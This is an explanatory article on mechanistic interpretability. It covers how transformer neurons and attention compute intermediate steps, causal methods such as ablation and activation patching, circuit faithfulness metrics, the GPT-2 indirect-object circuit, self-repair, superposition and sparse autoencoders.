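# How far neurons and their connections reveal the reasoning steps of deep networks

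## What happens inside a network between a question and its answer?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights, are set by training, an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts them until the network does its task well. Developers choose the procedure but do not directly design the mechanism it produces. In almost all cases they do not understand that mechanism, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work it out after training. Much of their recent work concerns intermediate steps, which are results that a network computes and uses on the way to an answer without including them in its output.

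In what has become a standard test case, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". A person would first identify the state as Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model may have computed something that stands for Texas and used it to find the capital, or it may have memorised the ending from a very similar sentence in its training data. Both would produce "Austin", so we cannot tell from the answer alone which happened.

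### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

Claude, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which may contain a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

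The layers that follow do not overwrite this vector. They add to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the rule for layer $i$ as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r$ is the residual stream at one position, $a$ is what the attention heads add and $m$ is what the MLP layer adds. The starting value $r^{(0)}$ is the vector for the token itself. Since everything is a sum, whatever one layer writes remains available to all the later ones unless some layer cancels it, a point that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, make much of.

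The network has to produce its answer from the vector at the last token of the prompt, "is". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) explains that at the first layer this vector encodes little more than the identity of the current token. Almost anything could follow "is". Whatever the vector later contains about Dallas, states or capitals has to come from other positions.

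Information moves between positions only through attention heads. If a model computes "Texas" at the token "Dallas", for example, the result can influence what happens at "is" only through attention. A head gives a weight to each position up to and including the current one, takes a transformed copy of some of the information there, and adds the weighted total to the current position's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that separate sets of weights determine where a head takes information from and what information it takes.

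The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then processes each position separately. The model's neurons are in these layers, and each layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers. Elhage and colleagues estimate that MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so an account that covered only attention would miss most of the model.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at "is" by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which yields one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities, and "Austin" gets the highest one. The computation from tokens to logits is called a forward pass, and each pass produces only one new token. To write the next one, the model appends "Austin" to the text and runs again.

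### What one neuron computes

In its simplest form a neuron does two things. It computes a single number, its activation, from the vector $x$ that the layer reads:

$$a = \varphi(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $w$ is the neuron's list of input weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\varphi$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then adds $a \cdot v$ to the residual stream, where $a$ is its activation and $v$ is a vector that is fixed once training ends. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that the prompt can therefore change how much the neuron writes but never the direction in which it writes.

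A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers, and suppose (real ones are never this tidy) that the first tracks Texas, the second tracks a request for a capital, and the third tracks Austin. At the token "is", after some layers, the vector is $x = (1, 1, 0)$: Texas yes, capital yes, Austin not yet. Give the neuron the input weights $w = (1, 1, 0)$, the constant $b = -1.5$ and the output vector $v = (0, 0, 4)$. Then

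$$a = \text{ReLU}(1 + 1 + 0 - 1.5) = 0.5$$

and the neuron adds $0.5 \times (0, 0, 4) = (0, 0, 2)$. The residual stream becomes $(1, 1, 2)$.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, and the first number is the logit for "Texas" and the third is the logit for "Austin". Before the neuron adds its output, "Texas" leads by 1 to 0, which gives it a softmax probability of 73%. Afterwards, "Austin" leads by 2 to 1 and has the 73%. Without the request for a capital, the input is $(1, 0, 0)$ and the sum is $-0.5$, which ReLU turns into zero, so the neuron adds nothing. The same happens when the input has a request for a capital but no Texas. The neuron therefore implements a logical AND. The Texas entry it takes as input is an intermediate step, because an earlier part of the network computed it and a later part used it.

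Most current models use a more complicated, gated design. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a product of two terms, a "gate" and an "up" term, each with its own input weights. An activation can therefore be strongly negative, and the neuron then pushes the residual stream in the direction opposite to $v$. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. This neuron adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, so the neuron would baffle anyone who looked only at what activates it.

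### Steps in the forward pass and steps on the page

Language models also reason in a different sense, by writing out intermediate steps. Asked a hard question, a model may write "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is..." before giving its answer. This text is called its chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to a scratchpad on which the model writes the result of part of the problem, then feeds the note back in as input. Lindsey and colleagues distinguish this from the multi-step reasoning that Claude 3.5 Haiku does "in its head", meaning during the forward pass.

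Within one forward pass, only layer 11 and later can use a result computed in layer 10, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. But when the model writes a result out as a token, that token becomes input to the next pass, where every layer can use it. The length of written reasoning is therefore limited only by how much text the model can handle. Written reasoning also leaves a record that people can read, though Hashim notes that this record is incomplete.

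How much a model can do without the scratchpad varies a lot. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports tests on questions that chain two or three facts, with no written reasoning allowed. Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model, answered 46% of the two-fact questions and 18% of the three-fact ones. With added filler text that counted from 1 to 300, it answered 60% and 34%. The counting contains nothing about the question, but it gives the network extra token positions to compute at. It adds no layers, so the gain presumably comes from more computation in parallel.

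Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses "recurrent depth", in which the network runs layers repeatedly before it writes a token, which would loosen the limit set by the number of layers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the report by saying that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. Hashim takes this to mean that Astra would still have to write down much of its reasoning.

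### Why the weights are not yet an explanation

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has all its weights and can calculate every activation on any prompt. But someone who repeats the arithmetic only gets "Austin" again, without learning whether the network used Texas as an intermediate step.

Networks are hard to understand partly because of their size. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a trained network as billions of weights in a dense web, with each neuron connected to thousands of others. Elhage and colleagues liken the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, which runs but means almost nothing to a reader. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty, since a compiled program usually had source code once and a network never did. Researchers also cannot assume that a network solves a problem as people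 would. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms. Researchers recognised this method only in retrospect, even though they had access to all the network's weights.

There is also a mathematical obstacle, because a single number in the residual stream has no meaning by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that the model would behave exactly the same if one rotated the whole stream and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. In the toy case, each of the three numbers would then hold a mixture of Texas, capital and Austin, but the input weights would change to match, so the neuron's activation would still be 0.5.

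The nonlinearity acts on each neuron's value separately, so mixing the values together first would change the result. Arora and colleagues call the neuron activations a "privileged basis" for this reason. This makes neurons a natural place to look for meaning, but it does not guarantee that the meaning is there. For years most researchers thought that it mostly was not, because a network may pack more concepts into a layer than the layer has neurons.

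By contrast, OpenAI found a satisfying explanation of how a small language model closes a string in Python code, which must end with the same type of quote mark, single or double, that opened it. The model was one of several trained with the vast majority of their weights forced to zero. An early MLP layer turns the opening mark into two signals, one for "this is a quote mark" and one for "single or double". A later attention operation finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit needs two neurons. It still does the task when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails when they delete the circuit's few connections. However, the task is trivial, the models are far smaller than commercial ones, and large parts of them are still unexplained.

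### Three levels of analysis, and three demands on an explanation

The usual division of the subject goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The paper made three claims, which it called speculative: networks contain understandable features, such as detectors for curves or dog heads; weights join these features into circuits; and similar features and circuits form in different networks. Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to transformers the next year, starting with models that had at most two layers and no MLP layers.

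For the Dallas question, analysing a single unit means finding out what makes one neuron fire and what it writes. There might be a neuron that fires on places in Texas. That would not show that it had anything to do with "Austin", since a unit can register a fact that no later step uses. Researchers also have to study how parts of the network interact, to see whether the Texas neuron feeds others that raise the logit of "Austin", and through which heads. They can then compare different networks to check whether the finding is peculiar to one model. Arora and colleagues put the Dallas question to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found units for Texas, as Lindsey and colleagues had when they traced the question in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers can also compare closely related networks. Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron of a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original, to find which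 neurons are responsible for the new behaviour.

Whether an explanation succeeds depends on what one wants from it. At a minimum, it should name the steps, from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Anyone could guess these from the question without examining the model, so the explanation also needs evidence that the model actually takes these steps.

A stricter test is whether the explanation predicts what an intervention will change. If the model uses an internal representation of Texas to reach its answer, replacing that representation with California's should produce California's capital. When Lindsey and colleagues made this replacement, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento". Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals.

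The hardest requirement for an explanation to meet is accounting for the whole output. An explanation can include a real step and correctly predict the result of an intervention, yet still leave out most of what produced the answer. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut at work alongside the two-step route, so "it goes by way of Texas" is true but incomplete. Arora and colleagues measure what an explanation leaves out by replacing everything outside the proposed circuit with average values and checking how much of the behaviour remains.

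In March 2025 the field was far from meeting this standard. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and even for those they thought they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand such mechanisms fully, but had shifted substantially towards work that was likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months.

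## How can researchers show that an internal part caused an answer?

A researcher who suspects that a model computes "Texas" on the way to "Austin" might first look for the state in the model's activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. The researcher records the residual stream at "is" for thousands of prompts about different cities and trains the probe to name each city's state. If the probe is 99% accurate, that shows little more than that the state can be worked out from the vector. The vector might contain only "Dallas", and the probe might have learned in its own training that Dallas is in Texas. Even if the network did compute the state, later layers might not use it.

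The toy network from the previous section illustrates the second problem. Suppose its residual stream had a fourth number that equals 1 whenever the city is in Texas, and the neuron's input weight on that number were zero. A probe could use the number to tell, without error, whether the city is in Texas, but changing the number would not change either logit.

Researchers have to change something inside the network and run it again. Their methods differ in what they replace, what they put in its place, and how far they let the change spread.

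### Taking a part out

Ablation replaces the activation of a part, such as a neuron or an attention head, with a value that should not carry the information being studied. The simplest choice is zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zero ablation gave noisy results, which they attributed to zero being an arbitrary value. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every prompt, later layers may rely on that vector, and removing it can disrupt processing unrelated to the question.

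Mean ablation instead replaces the part's activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. For the Dallas question, the set could be the same sentence with many different cities. The average still carries whatever these prompts share, such as the request for a capital, but it no longer identifies the state. Mean ablation tests whether the network needs what the part contributes on this prompt, whereas zero ablation tests whether it needs the part at all.

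Resample ablation replaces an activation with its value from one other prompt, such as the one about Chicago. The advantage is that the network does produce this value, whereas an average over fifty states may resemble nothing it computes. But a resampled activation also carries specific wrong information, so it can push the model towards "Springfield", while a mean would only fail to push it towards "Austin".

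### Copying activations between runs

Resample ablation is one direction of activation patching, a more general method that copies activations from one run into another. Researchers can insert an activation from the Chicago run into the Dallas run (noising) to test whether the answer depends on that part. They can also insert the activation from the Dallas run into the Chicago run (denoising) to test whether that part is enough to produce "Austin".

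These sound like two ways of measuring the same thing. They are not, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove. The toy neuron shows why. It adds 2 to the logit for "Austin" when the input has both Texas and a request for a capital, and otherwise adds nothing. Take a second prompt that has neither. Noising the Texas entry in the first prompt costs the full 2. Denoising it in the second prompt gains 0, because the request for a capital is still missing. The same entry looks essential by one measure and irrelevant by the other. In general,

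$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction}$$

where the interaction is the part of the effect that depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Here it is the whole 2.

The size of the interaction depends heavily on how different the two prompts are. On a grammar task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in a larger GPT-2 model. Because the ranking can depend on the direction of patching, a list of important heads is incomplete without stating which direction was used.

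Patching in either direction lets the change spread through everything downstream. Suppose that patching a head lowers the logit for "Austin". The head may write to the logits directly, or it may affect where a later head attends. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, separates these cases by testing the connection between two parts instead of one part's overall effect. It sends the replaced activation only along the routes from the head to a chosen receiver and keeps the other heads' activations as they were in the original run.

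Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests an entire explanation at once by treating it as a claim about which activations can be resample​d without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose later layers use only the state, Texas, from the "Dallas" position. Activations from a prompt about Houston should then work equally well, since Houston is also in Texas. The researcher makes every swap the explanation allows and checks whether the model still performs as well. If the logit for "Austin" drops, the model was using something specific to Dallas. The full method is often impractical because it treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

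### Scoring a circuit

Having found parts that matter one by one, researchers usually propose a circuit, a small set of parts that should account for the behaviour together. To score it they need a measure of the behaviour, typically the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Call this $m$. Write $M$ for the full model, $C$ for the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, $\bar{C}$ for the model with the circuit itself ablated, and $\varnothing$ for the model with everything ablated. Arora and colleagues, using mean ablation, define

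$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

with each $m$ averaged over many prompts. Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, the circuit alone 3.3, and the rest of the network without the circuit 1.2. Faithfulness is then $(3.3 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 0.8$, and completeness is $(1.2 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 0.2$.

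A perfect circuit scores 1 and 0. Alone, it does everything the full model does, so the top and bottom of the first fraction are equal. Without it, the rest of the network does no better than a network with everything ablated, so the top of the second fraction is zero. (The name is unfortunate, since lower completeness is better.)

Researchers need both scores because the two need not add up to 1. If a model contains two separate mechanisms and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them has a perfect faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because the other mechanism still produces the behaviour without it. If the behaviour needs two parts together, like the two inputs of the toy neuron, a circuit with only one of them scores 0 on both.

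Circuits can come close to the ideal on simple tasks. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). A circuit of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures.

### The indirect-object circuit of 2022

Four years ago, Wang and colleagues described the first detailed circuit for a natural task in a language model. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and was small even then. They gave it unfinished sentences about two people, like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and the average difference across all of them was 3.56.

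A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards through the model from the logits. They found 26 heads, in seven groups, that together carry out roughly this procedure.

At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and record its position. *Induction heads* provide the same information using *previous token heads*, which copy information about "John" to the token after it. At the end of the sentence, four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) use this information to make later heads attend less to "John". Three *name mover heads* then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two *negative name mover heads* lower the logit of the name they attend to, possibly to keep the model from being overconfident. There are also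 eight *backup name mover heads*.

Evidence beyond attention patterns supports the labels. To check that the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended to only one name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also reasoned that if the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect.

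When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all other attention heads, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Unlike Arora and colleagues' measure, this percentage does not subtract the score of a fully ablated model. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP layers in place, and the model could not do the task when they removed all the MLP layers after the first. The circuit therefore reveals almost nothing about what the neurons contribute.

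### Parts that take over

Wang and colleagues also tried removing all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer, because the eight backup heads, which do not normally play this role, took over the copying. Wang and colleagues suspected that this backup behavior came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random units and so favors networks that still work without them.

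Researchers now call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect, and it means that a part may have produced the answer even if ablating (removing) it changes nothing. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compare it to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so by the ablation test her throw made no difference.

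Philosophers handle this case by holding fixed that Billy's rock misses, then asking again whether Suzy's rock made a difference. In a network, that means keeping later parts at the values they had in the original run, so that they cannot compensate. When *Slaying the Hydra* scored the groups of the indirect-object circuit by ordinary patching, the backups scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. With later parts held fixed, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. But when the method had to search for circuits by itself, holding all the later parts fixed made the results worse on GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B.

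*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first removes the main parts, then ablates each of the others and ranks them by how much larger the effect is than in the intact network. Dormant backups rank high because ablating them has little effect in the intact network but a large one once the main parts are gone. The method recovered the known backup heads in GPT-2 small and also worked on eight models from other families.

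Because of the backups, Wang and colleagues did not trust faithfulness alone. A cruder version of their circuit, without the backup and negative heads, matched the full model even more closely, missing its score by 0.1 where the 26-head circuit missed by 0.46. They therefore set a stricter test of completeness than the formula above. Remove any subset $K$ of the circuit's heads from both the circuit and the full model, and the two should still perform alike:

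$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \approx 0$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But when they searched for the worst subset, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the score they were trying to explain. Something in the model was still missing from the account.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than patching only the 26 heads in the same circuit did. So once the circuit is patched, the other 118 heads together push the output toward the wrong name. A completeness score calculated from these figures would be negative.

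### What 87% is a measure of

The 87% score depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test of the 26 heads with small, reasonable changes. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating the heads at every token position also gave lower scores than Wang and colleagues' method, which spared the positions their circuit specified. Ablating only the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, gave much higher scores, and with averaged values at specific positions the median was well over 100%. Some combinations gave scores below 0%. The score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before calculating the percentage or the percentages were calculated first and then averaged.

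The scores also varied widely from sentence to sentence. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that recovers 150% on one sentence and 24% on the next averages 87% without explaining how the model handles either sentence.

Miller and colleagues argue that no ablation method is simply the correct one. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the share of earlier characters that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token. The third token is third in every prompt, so resampling from another prompt leaves this information intact and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, and the program fails. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task.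 Similarly, in GPT-2, mean ablation tests how the model picks a name when the next word is assumed to be one, while zero ablation also tests how the model determines that a name should come next. A faithfulness score is therefore close to meaningless without its ablation method, and comparing scores across papers is risky, since no two of the seven well-known studies that Miller and colleagues examined used the same method.

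### Comparing the methods

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this with *MIB*, a Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that holds the conditions constant. Its circuit track covers the indirect-object task, arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions, on four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each method is scored on circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network upwards, and their faithfulness is plotted against size. One score, CPR, is the area under this curve and is higher for circuits that do the task well. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1. Its ideal value is zero, and it rises when circuits do either better or worse than the full model.

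The best method overall was a form of gradient-based attribution, which estimates the effect of every connection from a handful of runs instead of patching each in turn. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22, against roughly 0.7 for random circuits. Exact patching did not reliably beat this estimate, scoring 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5. Mueller and colleagues attribute this partly to the computation exact patching requires, which forced them to use fewer examples, and partly to testing connections one at a time, which can miss joint effects. A purely correlational method, which checks whether one part's output resembles the next part's input without intervening on either, did worse than random circuits in three of eleven cases.

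Later entries improved on these results. For a 2025 competition on the benchmark, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025) report gains from combining several methods and from discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (*Matryoshka attribution*, 2026) trained a ranking of parts directly. At each step, they kept a random number of the top-ranked parts and adjusted the ranking so that the model still gave its answer. Their method took first place with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

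A circuit that behaves exactly like the full model has a CPR of 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits favor the right answer far more strongly than the model does, presumably because they leave out the parts that weaken that preference. *Matryoshka attribution* itself points out that CPR has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it. *Slaying the Hydra* measured the overshoot using CMD, the benchmark's other score, on which the Matryoshka circuits do badly despite leading on CPR. Averaged over twelve combinations of model and task, their CMD is about 0.92, against 0.24 for the paper's own method.

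*Slaying the Hydra* also checks how removing a circuit affects other tasks. For several leading methods, including Matryoshka, removal damaged other tasks more than the one the circuit was meant to explain in at least one case. The paper's own method avoids this problem and accounts for interactions, but with one fixed setting per model it was hardly more accurate than patching heads one by one (0.65 against 0.64 for the effect of removing the circuit). The gain in speed was clearer, with the slowest task in Llama 3.1 8B taking about 15 minutes instead of 97.

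The benchmark's second track tests intermediate steps more directly. A researcher might claim that certain directions in the residual stream hold the carried 1 in the sum 17 + 25. The test replaces the values along those directions with those from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the claim is right, the model should answer 32. With the best method and layer, the outcome matched the prediction 65% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 44% in Gemma 2 2B. On the easier multiple-choice questions, the best methods located the chosen answer almost perfectly. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are learned dictionaries meant to be easier to interpret, did no better than the plain coordinates of the vectors.

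Neither track requires a description of what each part of a circuit does. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), software increasingly finds the parts, but people still do most of the explaining. The paper introduces the first benchmark for AI agents that explain circuits, based on InterpBench, a collection of small models with known circuits. These models may be too easy. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* examined 129 compiled programs from InterpBench and found essentially no interaction between a part and the rest of the network in 99 of them, so an agent could do well on those without dealing with a backup head.

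## Why did single neurons seem unreadable, and what was used in their place?

Finding a circuit is of little use unless someone can say what its parts do. The natural way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours on this and concluded that the typical neuron in an image model was understandable. There were exceptions, such as a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

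Images generated to excite the neuron as much as possible contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with nothing to unite them. This is evidence against the neuron detecting a single subtle visual property that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle to understanding circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them applies to 25 possible pairs of meanings, and nobody can tell from its value which pairs matter.

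### The audits of 2023

In language models, neurons that respond to several unrelated things seemed to be the norm. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. To find out how typical this was, one member of the team scored the interpretability of a sample of neurons and their proposed replacements, without knowing which were which. The examples came from the whole range of each neuron's activations, because many neurons appear to have one meaning if one looks only at the strongest activations. A score above 8 meant roughly that the item was quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not even guess what it represented.

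OpenAI tried to automate the work of interpreting neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations, and the explanation was scored on how well the predictions matched the real activations. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more. The scores were low partly because GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the most confident explanations and found high error rates, and little or no sign that the neurons had the causal role the explanations implied.

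OpenAI's audit covered only what activates a neuron. Bills and colleagues recognized this limitation. A neuron that fires on full stops might help predict a capital letter or count sentences, and the explanation would be the same either way. In 2023, many researchers took the audits to mean that they needed to study a unit other than the neuron. In 2026, Arora and colleagues, among others, reopened the question by looking at what neurons do in circuits.

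### Five features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, of a kind whose activations can be negative, and the network needs to represent five features, A to E. It can give each one a direction in the plane, evenly spaced like the spokes of a wheel, 72 degrees apart. When a feature is present, the network adds a vector of length 1 in that direction. A later layer reads the feature back by taking the dot product of the total with the same direction. For two vectors of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. If only A is present, the reading for A is therefore 1, but the readings for its neighbours B and E are not zero. They are

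$$\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$$

Researchers call this false signal interference. The readings for C and D, which are 144 degrees away from A, are $\cos 144^\circ \approx -0.81$.

| Features present | Reading for A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

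The later layer can correct this with a constant and a ReLU. If it subtracts 0.31 from each reading and turns negative results into zero, A alone gives 0.69 for A and zero for the others. A and B together are also read correctly. But when A and C are present together, only B's reading stays above zero, so the network detects an absent feature and misses both present ones.

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five features is present half the time, independently of the others, two or more are present on 81% of inputs, and the scheme fails. If each is present 1% of the time, that happens on about one input in 1,000. The network then represents all five features almost perfectly, whereas without overlap it could represent only two. Many of the features a language model needs are rare in this sense. For example, very little text is about Texas, and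 hardly any of that text is also about password-cracking tools.

Real layers also have many more dimensions. In 512 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.04, so a layer can hold many more than 512 features before the interference becomes serious. Bricken and colleagues describe the result as a small network approximately simulating a much larger and sparser one.

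The same picture explains polysemantic neurons. If the first neuron's activation is the horizontal coordinate and A points along that axis, the neuron's activation is 1 for A and 0.31 for both B and E. The inputs that activate it would therefore cover three unrelated subjects.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can be at right angles to one another and still not line up with the neurons, so that each neuron responds to a mixture of features. Bricken and colleagues found another case when they tried to prevent superposition by letting only one neuron fire at a time, and the neurons could still be polysemantic. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must handle four equally common situations that each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires only in the first situation,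 the model gets that one right and has to guess among three words otherwise, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires in two of them, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers can try to find those directions from the activations. This is feasible only if they assume that nearly all features have zero strength on any given input. Without that assumption, even if the directions were known, working out the strengths of 4,096 features from 512 numbers would mean solving 512 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which have no unique solution.

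A sparse autoencoder builds in this assumption. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on activations recorded from the first. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from these strengths:

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at 1, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

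$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

averaged over the recorded activations. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. (Without the fixed length, training could get round the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the columns to match.) Nothing in the loss mentions meaning. The hope is that the directions which describe the activations most economically will be the ones the network uses.

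Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer model. The version they studied most closely had 4,096 features, including one for Hebrew script. The most similar neuron had a correlation of just 0.1 with this feature, and a search found no neuron whose strongest examples were mainly Hebrew. In the blind scoring, the features had a median score of 12, compared with 0 for the neurons. When the researchers held a feature at a high value, the model produced text that matched the feature's description.

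The method scaled well, at least in engineering terms. The largest dictionary for the one-layer model had 131,072 features, or 256 for every neuron. Within a year or so, researchers had trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, including one for GPT-4 with 16 million features.

### Imitating a layer instead of rewriting its activations

An autoencoder trained on the input of an MLP layer might show that "Texas" and "capital" are active before the layer, and one trained on the output might show that "Austin" is active after it. Neither shows how the layer got from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". To find out, a researcher still has to trace the connection through thousands of neurons, which the autoencoders were meant to avoid.

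A transcoder has almost the same design but a different target. It takes the MLP layer's input $x$ and learns to predict the layer's output:

$$L = \|\text{MLP}(x) - (W_d f(x) + b_d)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

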